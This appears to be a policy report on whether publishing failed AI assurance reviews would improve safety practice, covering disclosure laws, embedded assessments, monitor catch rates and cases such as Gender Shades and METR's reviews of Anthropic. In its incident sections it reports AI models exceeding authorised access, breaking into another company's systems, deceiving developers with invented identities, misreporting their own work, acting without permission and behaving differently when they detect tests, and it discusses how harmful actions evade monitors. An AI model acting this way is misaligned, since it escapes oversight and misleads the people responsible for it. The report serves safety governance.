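# Would publishing failed AI assurance reviews improve safety practice across the industry?

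## AI assurance reviews and who sees their results today

An AI assurance review is a structured check, by someone other than the team responsible, of whether an AI developer's safety claims are true and supported by evidence. A safety claim is a developer's stated conclusion about a risk or a safeguard, such as that the risk of a certain kind of harm is very low. Policymakers care most about reviews of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A developer fails a review when the reviewer concludes that a claim is false, that the evidence does not support it, or that the company falls short of a stated standard. People who want these failures published expect other developers to look for the same fault in their own systems, or to take more care because a reviewer could name them next. Sceptics worry that publication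 will make staff and reviewers less frank, and that attackers will read the reports.

Suppose a developer states that its chatbot is very unlikely to help anyone make a nerve agent, because a filter reads every request and blocks the dangerous ones. A reviewer first splits this claim into parts that could each be wrong. The reviewer asks whether the filter runs on all traffic or some business customers go without it, how often it misses a dangerous request, and whether anybody looks when it raises an alarm. The reviewer then writes five hundred requests that the filter should stop, some plain and others disguised as fiction or spread over several conversations, and counts how many get through. Say that forty do, nearly all in languages the developer never tested. That weakness is a finding. To reach a verdict, the reviewer must also judge whether a filter with this gap still justifies the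 words "very unlikely", and two competent reviewers could disagree about that.

A member of the public usually could not do the same from the developer's published documents. *From Claim to Check*, a paper by Chaudhury at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), examined 61 claims about performance, safety and reliability from 16 public documents by 12 model creators. It used a six-field rubric to assess whether a reader could validate each claim using only the information that came with it. Only 21% of the claims, about 13, were directly verifiable. The main obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure and lack of access to the evaluation setting.

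The study is small, and Chaudhury calls it a proof of concept. A different rubric would give a different figure, and the 21% covers claims about performance as well as safety. The remaining claims may still be true, even though readers have no way to check them. The obstacles to checking claims are more informative than the percentage. Developers could fix vague wording and missing procedures by writing better documents, and Chaudhury proposes a disclosure standard for this purpose. Better documents would help much less with missing access, because they can't let a reader question an unreleased model or observe whether an alarm goes unanswered.

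*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes a related argument for outside audits, that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them. Some of its 48 authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, so they have an interest in seeing more of them, but Chaudhury's result supports the same point. Outsiders depend on someone else to do the checking and to tell them the result.

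### Who does the reviewing, and with what access

The reviewers closest to an AI system are the developer's own employees, in audit or safety teams separate from the team that built it. They can see a great deal, but they answer to the company. Non-profit groups such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), Apollo Research and Redwood Research, and government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, review systems from outside by agreement with developers. In the United States, an executive order of 2 June 2026 asks companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

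Commercial auditors are at an earlier stage. Brundage and colleagues want many more of them, quickly, but worry that audits could become a box-ticking exercise. So they propose accrediting auditors and creating a supervisory body like the one that oversees the accountants of American listed companies. They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties and work under standard terms of engagement, so that a company cannot shop around for a lenient reviewer.

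Most outside reviews of frontier models have used an application programming interface (API), the kind of channel paying customers use to send prompts to a model and get answers back. Sometimes the developer supplies an unreleased version, or one without the usual refusals. In the nerve-agent example, a reviewer with this access can count the disguised requests that get through, but can't learn from it who reads the alarms or whether the company's own staff use the model with no filter.

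An embedded assessment is meant to address those questions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a review in which independent evaluators get access close to an employee's, typically while working in the developer's offices. They can examine monitoring systems and training environments, interview staff, and read activity logs and incident reports. They can also investigate unexpected findings instead of keeping to an agreed list of tests. Working on site helps protect the developer's secrets, because the developer can show evaluators material that it would never send out of the building. Inspectors already work this way in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

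Charnock and colleagues press for this kind of access because some of the worst recent failures happened inside companies. During internal testing, OpenAI models bypassed restrictions on their internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Testing a finished model through an API does not examine the internal controls that failed there. Embedded assessments are very new. METR carried out the first at Anthropic in March 2026 and, with Redwood Research, a second at OpenAI that summer. Both were short and narrow, and the chief executives of the two companies have since committed to hosting more.

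Publishing an unfavourable report also poses a greater risk to a company that gives reviewers deeper access than to one that lets them see only what its customers see. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that developers may fear what embedded evaluators will uncover, since improprieties carry legal and reputational risk.

How much a verdict is worth depends partly on this access, and Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to express the difference. At level 1, the best of current practice, the reviewer relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Level 2, their near-term goal for the leading developers, uses more non-public information and covers the whole company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, and only at level 4 could auditors rule out material deception by the company.

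### Who must hear of a bad result

Where no law applies, the contract between developer and reviewer determines who sees the results. Brundage and colleagues report that developers who give outsiders access to non-public information usually do so under custom contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. A contract might let the developer remove passages from the report (a redaction right) or block its publication (a publication veto). So when no bad review of a company is public, outsiders cannot tell whether every review went well or the company withheld some.

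Six laws and voluntary arrangements now bear on this for frontier developers. Their position in December 2026 is as follows.

| Law or arrangement | Status | Outside review | Where a bad result must go |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary; signed 29 September 2026 | Each company to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 | A committee of the company's own board |
| US government testing before release | Voluntary; executive order of 2 June 2026 | By the government | The federal government, in confidence |
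| Illinois SB 315 | Law; takes effect 1 January 2027, audits from 1 January 2028 | Annual independent audit | The public and the state, with redactions |
| California SB 53 | Law; in force since 1 January 2026 | None required | Nobody has a right to the review; the public gets the developer's summary of its risk assessments |
| New York RAISE Act | Law; takes effect 1 January 2027 | None required | As in California |
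| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary code under a binding law | Independent external evaluators | The European Commission's AI Office; the public gets a summary only in some cases |

The White House accord calls for the least disclosure by companies. Its six participants are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, gives the accord's title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and treats it as self-regulation. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote its main terms. Each company is to set up "robust internal controls", hire an "independent external auditor" to assess whether they work, and form a board committee to evaluate the internal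 and external auditors' reports. The text leaves open the possibility that Congress will later make these steps law.

In early December the companies agreed on a set of deadlines with the administration's AI task force, which are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire its external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company also aims to hold a meeting of its independent board committee by then. The dated commitments do not include completing the audits or publishing the auditors' reports, so a company could meet all of them and still share a damning audit only with its directors.

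Government testing under the June order is hardly more visible. The order provides for a clearinghouse to review and share information on security vulnerabilities, so other organisations might learn of some findings. But as of September 2026, the government had not published even the framework for its reviews. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from policy advocates and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), described the process as confidential and urged President Trump to release the framework.

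Illinois has gone furthest towards publication. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe its annual independent audit as a significant step beyond the laws of California and New York. The audit requirement applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The Act also requires these developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. That term covers a model's material contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as one involving expert-level help with a biological weapon.

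From 2028 the auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied. The developer pays the auditor but may not tie payment to the result, and neither may hold a financial interest in the other. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, though the developer can insist on measures such as reading on site and limits on note-taking. The report must describe any material deviation from the Act's requirements and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must put a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website within 30 days of receiving the report.

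A bad result must therefore be published, with two qualifications. The first is that the developer decides what to redact. It may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, notes that this gives developers discretion. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and embarrassment is not a permitted reason. The state's copy has the same redactions, so the Act does not routinely give the regulator more than the public sees. Brundage and colleagues instead favour giving outsiders a summary or redacted version and giving the full report to the board, executives and, in some cases, regulators.

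The other qualification is that the audit mainly checks whether a company follows its own framework, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass. But the same section of the Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. The auditor has to assess compliance with the whole section, so a safety claim like the one about the nerve agent would seem to fall within the audit. Nobody has yet carried out an audit under the Act, so it is unknown how deeply auditors will test such claims.

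The fines are small for companies of this size. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the state's attorney general can pursue these fines. For the smallest company that the audit duty covers, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Akerman, another law firm, sees the law as a transparency requirement that leaves the public to draw its own conclusions. If the Illinois audits change how developers behave, publicity will probably have influenced them more than fines.

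Under the Act, developers also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of AI, by default every three months. These summaries are confidential and exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

The original version of New York's RAISE Act would have required large developers to hire a third party for a similar annual compliance audit and to publish a redacted version of the report. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amended law drops this requirement, which brings it into line with California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to make rules under it.

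In both states, a large developer must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. The requirement about evaluators is weak, because a company can truthfully report that an outside group tested the model for three weeks and leave out the group's own report. The company is not allowed to mislead the public about catastrophic risk, but it still writes the summary of its own assessment. Lawyers at Akerman note that neither state yet has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its framework.

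In the European Union, review results go first to the regulator. Developers can sign the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which binds them whether or not they sign. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models since August 2026. An appendix to the code's safety chapter, which Charnock and colleagues cite, commits signatories to having qualified independent outsiders evaluate their models. Signatories report on their risk assessments to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They must publish a summary only if, and to the extent that, it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. An unfavourable evaluation should therefore reach a regulator that can act on it, but rival developers may never learn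 of it.

Of the six arrangements, only the Illinois Act will compel a developer to publish an independent reviewer's own report, and it will not do so before 2028. The Act may not survive in its present form until then. It lets a developer comply instead through a designated federal law, regulation or guidance document that requires substantially equivalent independent audits, and the listed conditions do not mention publication. The federal government could also override the Act. President Trump ordered a task force to be created to challenge state AI laws in court, although Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* found no sign by June 2026 that the administration had sued a state. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. The bill would also override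 state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). If Congress passed it in that form before 2028, the Illinois audits might never begin.

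## What counts as failing a review and what counts as publishing the failure

A review tests a developer's claim, so failing depends on what the developer promised as well as on how the system behaves. Suppose a developer lets AI agents write much of its code, and a second AI system, the monitor, reads each action and raises an alarm at harmful ones. If the developer claims that the monitor catches 95% of harmful actions and a reviewer shows that it catches 80%, the developer fails the review. If it had claimed 75%, it would have passed with the same monitor. The number of failed reviews is therefore a poor guide to which company is the most dangerous.

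Findings, incidents, near misses and poor benchmark scores can each lead to a failed review, but none of them is a failed review in itself. Suppose the reviewer notices that the monitor skips every action between midnight and one o'clock, while the company copies its logs. That is a finding, and a developer can have a dozen findings and still pass if its claim holds despite them. If an agent deletes a customer's files during that hour, the company has had an incident, whether or not a reviewer was present. If the agent sends the delete command but lacks permission to delete anything, the company has had a near miss. A poor benchmark score, meaning a low result on a fixed set of test tasks, matters to a review only when it contradicts a claim or falls below a standard.

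It can be hard to tell a finding from a failed review. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026, OpenAI stated that the model was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. Britain's AI Security Institute then ran GPT-6 Astra through simulations. Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the institute found the model carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. Among other things, the model invented identities to deceive software developers. It often appeared to know that it was in a simulation, so it might act differently in real work. These results are in tension with OpenAI's claim, but they would count as a failed review only if the institute also concluded that the claim was false or unsupported.

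### False, unsupported or impossible to check

A reviewer can reach an unfavourable verdict for three reasons, and each calls for a different response from the developer. The simplest is that the claim is false because the monitor misses more than the developer said. The developer must then repair the monitor or withdraw the claim.

A claim can also be true while the evidence for it is too weak. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer's own records may show that it tested a monitor only against weak attacks, or left out parts of the system. In one published review, METR accepted a developer's conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. In such cases, the developer should show readers a better test, but may not need to change the safeguard.

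A developer may also refuse to give the reviewer something that the verdict depends on. Strictly speaking, the claim is then unsupported too, but readers need to know about the refusal, because "unsupported" suggests that the reviewer looked at the evidence and found a gap. After a refusal, the reviewer may have learned nothing about the safeguard. Reviewers already face limits on access. Charnock and colleagues report that METR and Redwood Research could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data when they investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI.

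A company's refusal to share information should count as a failure when the reviewer can name the missing item and explain why the verdict depends on it. Some refusals should not count, because a reviewer can judge a monitor without seeing the company's plans for its next product. Charnock and colleagues also want developers to give the evaluator a specific reason for each refusal.

A developer's statement that it meets a standard is also a claim that a reviewer may find false, unsupported or impossible to check.

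### When the measurement is uncertain

Real results are rarely as clear as a measured 80% against a claimed 95%. Suppose the reviewer tests the monitor on a sample of harmful actions and it catches 88%, with a 95% confidence interval from 80% to 96%. The interval is roughly the range of true catch rates compatible with the sample. The claimed 95% lies just inside it, so the reviewer has not shown that the claim is false.

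The result does not support the claim either, since it is also compatible with a true rate of 80%. The gap matters more than it seems, because the harm comes from the actions the monitor misses. At 95% it misses 5 harmful actions in every 100. At 88% it misses 12, more than twice as many, and at 80% it misses 20.

The verdict then depends on what else the developer can show. If its own figure comes from a large test on a similar mix of actions, the claim may still hold when the two results are taken together, and the reviewer should not report a failure. If the figure comes from a test with easy attacks, the reviewer's sample is the better evidence and the claim is unsupported. If the developer will not share its test, the reviewer may have to report that the claim cannot be checked.

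More testing could settle the matter. The width of the interval shrinks with the square root of the number of tests, so halving it takes about four times as many tests. If the larger test again gave 88%, the interval would run from about 84% to 92%, and the reviewer could call the claim false. A reviewer with three weeks on site may not have time to run that many.

A well-written standard specifies in advance whether uncertainty counts for or against the developer. Suppose the developer's policy sets a minimum catch rate of 85%. The monitor passes if the policy requires only that the best estimate reach 85%, but fails if the developer must show with high confidence that the true rate is at least 85%, because the interval extends down to 80%. Many claims probably don't specify which test applies, given the ambiguous wording that Chaudhury found.

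A newspaper could report any of these unfavourable verdicts in the same words, as a safety system that failed its test. A published verdict is therefore much more useful if the reviewer states the kind of failure and gives the measurement with its interval.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, a failure that stopped a release

The definition is harder to apply when a company fails its own review and acts on the result. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), published in the Wall Street Journal on 28 September 2026, reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an update meant for ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. The article called this a rare case of a major developer dropping a new release over safety. OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Journal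 that the model was worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also continued with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

In a statement, Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance that ability against unauthorised behaviour. A model can also fail because the standard has risen, and OpenAI says it had strengthened its alignment thresholds after the Hugging Face break-in. But Jain's comparison suggests that GPT-6.1 Astra really was worse than its predecessor in these two respects.

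If the people who tested the model were separate from the team that trained it, this was a failed internal review, judged by the company's own standard. The tests refuted a claim that OpenAI had not yet made publicly, that the model was safe to release.

It is less clear that OpenAI published the failure. Ray (2026) writes in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company confirmed its decision only after the Journal's story appeared. But Jain had given the Journal an interview, so an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI would have announced the decision unprompted. The public learned the verdict and the two problem areas. Neither Beaumont nor IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) gives a test score or the standard the model had to meet, so readers can't judge how far it fell short.

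With so little detail, readers could also draw the wrong conclusion. A week earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation. Anyone following the news could easily have connected those incidents with GPT-6.1 Astra, but IANS points out that the reports did not establish a link.

The case raises the worry that publication would punish a process that worked. OpenAI's tests found the fault before customers had the model, and the company gave up a launch on the eve of its annual developer conference. Jackson thinks the company deserves "a fair bit of credit", but reports that users promised to switch to Anthropic's models and that investors seemed to react badly to talk of safety problems. A rival that had tested less would have had nothing to disclose. If a company loses customers whenever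 its own tests stop a release, it has a reason to test less, make the tests easier to pass or avoid writing down the results.

GPT-6.1 Astra is only weak evidence for this worry. The users Jackson mentions were reacting to the delay, which might have annoyed them whatever the reason, and Jackson does not show that many of them left. Still, a publication rule could easily create the problem. A tally that gave OpenAI one failure for withholding a model, and another company one failure for assuring the public that a dangerous model was safe, would penalise the more careful company. A fair record would list the developer's decision next to the verdict. It would also leave out the many tests a model fails during training, and start when a company decides whether to release the model or use it internally.

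Jackson mainly objects to a private company making such a decision alone. OpenAI has said it will build later versions on the same base model while it works on these faults. For now, outsiders cannot check this, and doing so would require much more information than a verdict and two reasons.

### How much to publish, and to whom

Charnock and colleagues distinguish four levels of publication for embedded assessments, and the levels suit other reviews equally well. Here is how they apply to the monitor that may or may not catch 95% of harmful actions.

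| Level | What the public would learn | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Not even that a review took place | Developers have little reason to refuse a review | No public pressure to fix anything |
| A statement that a review occurred | Which developer took part, the purpose and the dates | Confirms that an outsider looked | Readers may mistake taking part for passing |
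| A summary | That the 95% claim is unsupported, what access the reviewer had, the main uncertainties and the recommendations | Readers learn the verdict | Readers cannot check the evidence behind it |
| A detailed report | Also how the reviewer tested the monitor, the 88% with its interval, and what kinds of action got through | Outsiders can check the reasoning, and other developers can learn from it | More work, and a greater risk of exposing secrets and weaknesses |

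A failure counts as published only if at least a summary of the review is public, because a bare statement leaves out the verdict. The disclosure about GPT-6.1 Astra falls a little short of a summary, because the public heard the verdict and the reasons but little about the methods or the uncertainties.

The public may also learn less than the agreement between developer and reviewer suggests. Charnock and colleagues describe an exit clause that lets the developer block publication of the findings as long as the public learns the review's purpose and dates. A bare statement that the review took place then replaces the planned detailed report. Developers have the most reason to use the clause when the result is bad. If companies with good results always published them, readers could take a bare statement as a sign of a bad result, but there have been too few reviews so far to infer this safely.

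Redaction can have a similar effect on a smaller scale. Under the terms of the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the engagement's scope and terms. Charnock and colleagues want a narrower right that covers sensitive information but not merely unfavourable findings, and they want the reviewer to state whether a redaction affects the conclusions. They also expect disputes over what belongs in a summary. A developer might want to omit a near miss because it did no harm, even though it revealed an important weakness. They recommend a detailed report at least every quarter and a published response in which the developer lists the recommendations it will adopt and explains why it rejects others.

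The main alternative to publication is sharing a result with a restricted audience. Inside the company, the reviewer can take serious concerns to a senior employee responsible for safety and then to the board. Charnock and colleagues propose eventually adding a government body, which would receive a largely unredacted report on the gravest unresolved cases. A regulator can read details that nobody would want published, but, as with the EU code, other developers may never hear of the fault.

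If a report goes only to other developers, their engineers can look for the same fault, but customers and investors don't learn of the failure and so exert no pressure. Confidential near-miss schemes work on a similar principle. Restricting the audience does not guarantee that documents stay private. Charnock and colleagues warn that incident reports and board minutes may become subject to compelled disclosure once a company has shared them, which gives developers a reason to withhold them.

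### How to measure improvement across the industry

Publishing a failed review could make the reviewed company safer without changing the rest of the industry. To find an effect on the industry, a researcher has to determine whether other developers work more safely than they would have if the review had stayed private.

One workable measure is how often other developers fix a fault that a reviewer has found elsewhere. Suppose reviewers find twenty faults at various companies, publish ten and report the other ten privately, only to the company concerned. Later reviews of other developers use dated records to identify 40 cases in which a developer had one of the published faults at the time, and 40 in which a developer had one of the private faults. Within six months, developers had fixed 24 of the first 40 and 14 of the second. The rates are 60% and 35%, so publication would have raised the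 repair rate by 25 percentage points. Without the private group, a researcher would credit publication with all 24 repairs, although developers find and fix many faults by themselves.

Ideally, reviewers would select at random which faults to publish. If they used their own judgment, they would probably publish the faults that are safe to describe and easy to fix, and comparing those with the unpublished faults would make publication look more effective than it is.

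Simpler measures of safety practice have serious flaws. Severe incidents are rare, and a company that looks harder for them will report more. The share of reviews that developers pass is even less reliable, because they can raise it by claiming less. A company that changes "95%" to "most" in a claim about its monitor can improve its pass rate without improving the monitor. Reviewers can avoid this problem by testing every developer against the same standard each year. Such tests would also detect deterrence spillover, where a developer tightens controls that no report has mentioned because it fears the next report will be about its own systems.

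Average results can also be misleading, because the White House accord has only six participants and one company can shift the average noticeably. A single careless developer could cause a catastrophe, so the weakest developer's results matter at least as much as the average.

### The four premises

The argument for publishing failed reviews depends on four premises. One is that developers respond to a published failure by fixing the fault. This requires someone whose opinion matters to the developer, such as a customer, an investor or a regulator, to notice the verdict and understand it. The developer must also be able to fix the fault, and must prefer doing so to rewording the claim, disputing the method or looking for a more lenient reviewer. Even then, this premise alone makes only one company safer. The effect spreads if other developers take more care because they expect to be reviewed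 too.

Reviews must also stay frequent and candid. Unless the law requires reviews, developers have to keep inviting reviewers in. Developers' staff have to tell the reviewers what they know, and the reviewers have to report bad news about companies whose cooperation they will need again. Some loss is tolerable, however. If a published review leads to an average of three repairs across the industry and a private review leads to two, publication still produces more repairs as long as the number of reviews falls by less than a third.

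The third premise is that other developers learn something they would not have learned otherwise. At least one of them has to share the fault, or rely on the same flawed test, without knowing it. Its engineers have to read the report and find enough detail to act on. Developers would learn little from a fault peculiar to another company's software or from a heavily redacted summary. The premise is also hard to meet because developers already learn about faults from research papers, private warnings and employees who change jobs.

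Finally, attackers have to gain less from publication than defenders do. A list of the harmful actions that the monitor missed is useful to the engineers improving it, and equally useful to anyone trying to get past it or a similar monitor at another company. For defenders to benefit more, the developer has to close the gap before anyone exploits it, or the reviewer has to describe it in a way that helps repair more than attack. Other developers with the same gap also have to act quickly, since attackers can learn about their weakness from the report. The attackers could include AI agents of the kind the monitor is meant to watch, if they come across the report.

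## Negative AI reviews that were published and what developers did next

Few reviewers have published an unfavourable verdict on an AI system, and fewer have later measured how the developer responded. The best evidence comes from facial analysis, a simpler technology than the models that frontier developers now sell.

### Facial analysis

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that labels a photographed face as male or female. They ran 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries through products from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the Chinese company that sells Face++. The products' error rates were at most 0.8% for men with lighter skin, but ranged from 20.8% to 34.7% for women with darker skin.

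Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini then checked whether naming the companies had made a difference. For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), they ran the same photographs through the companies' products again in August 2018. They also tested products from two companies the first study had not named, Amazon and Kairos, a smaller American firm.

| Company | Named in *Gender Shades* | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error on darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Error on all faces, August 2018 |
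|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

This is the closest thing to a controlled experiment on publishing AI reviews. Five companies selling the same kind of product were given the same test in the same month, but the first audit had named only three of them. Those three had all released new versions within seven months of that audit and had cut their error rates on darker-skinned women by at least 17.7 percentage points.

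The main gap is that Buolamwini and Gebru did not test Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so nobody knows how much those two had improved. They might have been even worse a year earlier, but the named companies probably still improved more. IBM improved least of these, by 17.7 points. To match it, Amazon would have had to start from an error rate of about 49%, almost as bad as tossing a coin, and Kairos from about 40%, worse than any product in the first study. With only five companies, which the researchers did not pick at random, the reason for the difference could still be something other than publicity, such as a new version that was already on its way.

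The comparison also can't separate the effect of publicity from that of private notice. Buolamwini and Gebru sent the three companies their results before the paper came out, so the companies learned of the fault and the coming publicity at about the same time. If the companies had received only a private email, with no paper to follow, they might have made the same repairs or none at all.

Who measures the improvement also matters. IBM announced in February 2018 that a new version of its software had cut the error on darker-skinned women nearly tenfold in the company's own test. Raji and Buolamwini found that the error had only about halved. But their retest reused the original photographs, so it would have overstated the performance of any company that had tuned its software to similar pictures.

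Amazon and Kairos are the most interesting cases for judging the effect on a whole industry. Both could read *Gender Shades* from February 2018 and could easily have checked their own products for the fault it described. Six months later both companies' products still had it, so a rival's public failure and the fear of being named next had not been enough to get it fixed by then. When Raji and Buolamwini named Amazon, the company disputed the result. It objected that they had tested an outdated version, and said its own tests of a newer one had found no significant difference in accuracy between ethnic groups.

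Anyone could repeat these tests by paying for access to the product, but a similar follow-up on a frontier developer's internal controls would need the developer's cooperation.

### Hiring tools in New York City

Buolamwini and Gebru published voluntarily, but New York City tried making publication mandatory with Local Law 144, which it began to enforce in July 2023. The law covers software that scores or ranks candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor check it every year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity, and must post a summary of the results on its website.

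The auditor's main figure is the impact ratio, which is the share of one group that the tool selects divided by the share of the group that it selects most often. If a tool picks 30 of every 100 men and 21 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Courts and regulators in the United States often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of discrimination. However, the city's law sets no minimum ratio and does not require an employer that posts a bad one to fix the tool.

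*Null Compliance* (Lucas Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found that 18 of them, fewer than 5%, had posted an audit. Thirteen employers had posted the notice that the law requires for job applicants. Nearly all the posted audits gave impact ratios above 0.8.

The missing audits do not prove that the other 373 employers broke the law. The law applies only where a tool substantially assists or replaces a human decision, and in practice each employer judges whether its own tool does. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such software, or it might be ignoring its duty. It might also have decided that a recruiter's opinion still counts for more than the score, which would put the tool outside the law. Wright and colleagues could not distinguish these cases from outside, so they called the result "null compliance". The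 good scores are also hard to interpret, because an employer with a bad audit can conclude that the law never applied to it and publish nothing.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city enforces the law, which suggests that breaches were more common than the city thought. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied largely on complaints, and had received two in two years. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, operators misdirected three-quarters of them.

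Local Law 144 has produced hardly any published failures, so it offers little evidence about how companies respond to them. It is more useful as a warning against writing a law that leaves companies much room to decide they are exempt. The Illinois audit duty leaves developers less room to do so because it depends on computing power and revenue.

### METR's first reviews of Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the fullest public record of criticism of a frontier developer and the developer's response. In a risk report, Anthropic presents its evidence that its models pose little danger of catastrophe.

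The series began with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 would act on its own in a way that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. METR agreed, but thought parts of the argument were overconfident. Anthropic had said staff would probably notice signs of a dangerous goal because Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that a model might act on such a goal almost by instinct, without mentioning it in the reasoning that staff can read.

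METR graded the issues it raised as minor, significant or critical, and only a critical one would probably have changed the overall conclusion. An earlier version of the review contained 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version contained 9 minor and 3 significant issues, some of them new. At least 11 of the original 23 were therefore no longer in the published version, and METR wrote that Anthropic's revisions had dealt with many of them.

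METR also asked whether Opus 4's training had penalised the model for what it wrote in its reasoning, since such pressure may teach a model to leave out the incriminating parts. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that it may not have been negligible, and revised sections of its report.

All this happened before publication. The prospect of publicity might have caused it, though publicity itself did not. Anthropic had asked METR to comment publicly, and Anthropic's staff knew while revising the report that an outsider's criticism would appear beside it.

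In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and again doubted some of the support for that conclusion. Its main objection concerned Anthropic's alignment assessment, a set of tests for whether a model behaves as its developer intends. METR thought that the model might recognise when it was being tested in some cases, which would make the results less informative. It also pointed to mild misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected that it had missed more.

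METR published one review of the version of Anthropic's report it was shown on 11 February and another of a revised version from 3 March, and advised readers to use the first review. It expected Anthropic to update the public report to resemble the March version. Publishing both reviews is a simple way to keep a record of what was wrong. If METR had released only the second, readers would have seen a better report and a milder review, with less evidence that a reviewer had found anything to correct. METR also received five passages that Anthropic left out of the public report.

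### May 2026, a failed review

The verdict that most clearly counts as a failure came from METR on 8 May 2026. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

Much of the dispute was about a survey in which Anthropic had asked its staff how they used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because few people had answered, the answer options were too coarse and the questions were poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's more basic objection was that AI could greatly speed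 up research, and so add to the danger, well before it could do all of the research alone.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. METR's own tests indicated that the model could not do research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating one of those fields.

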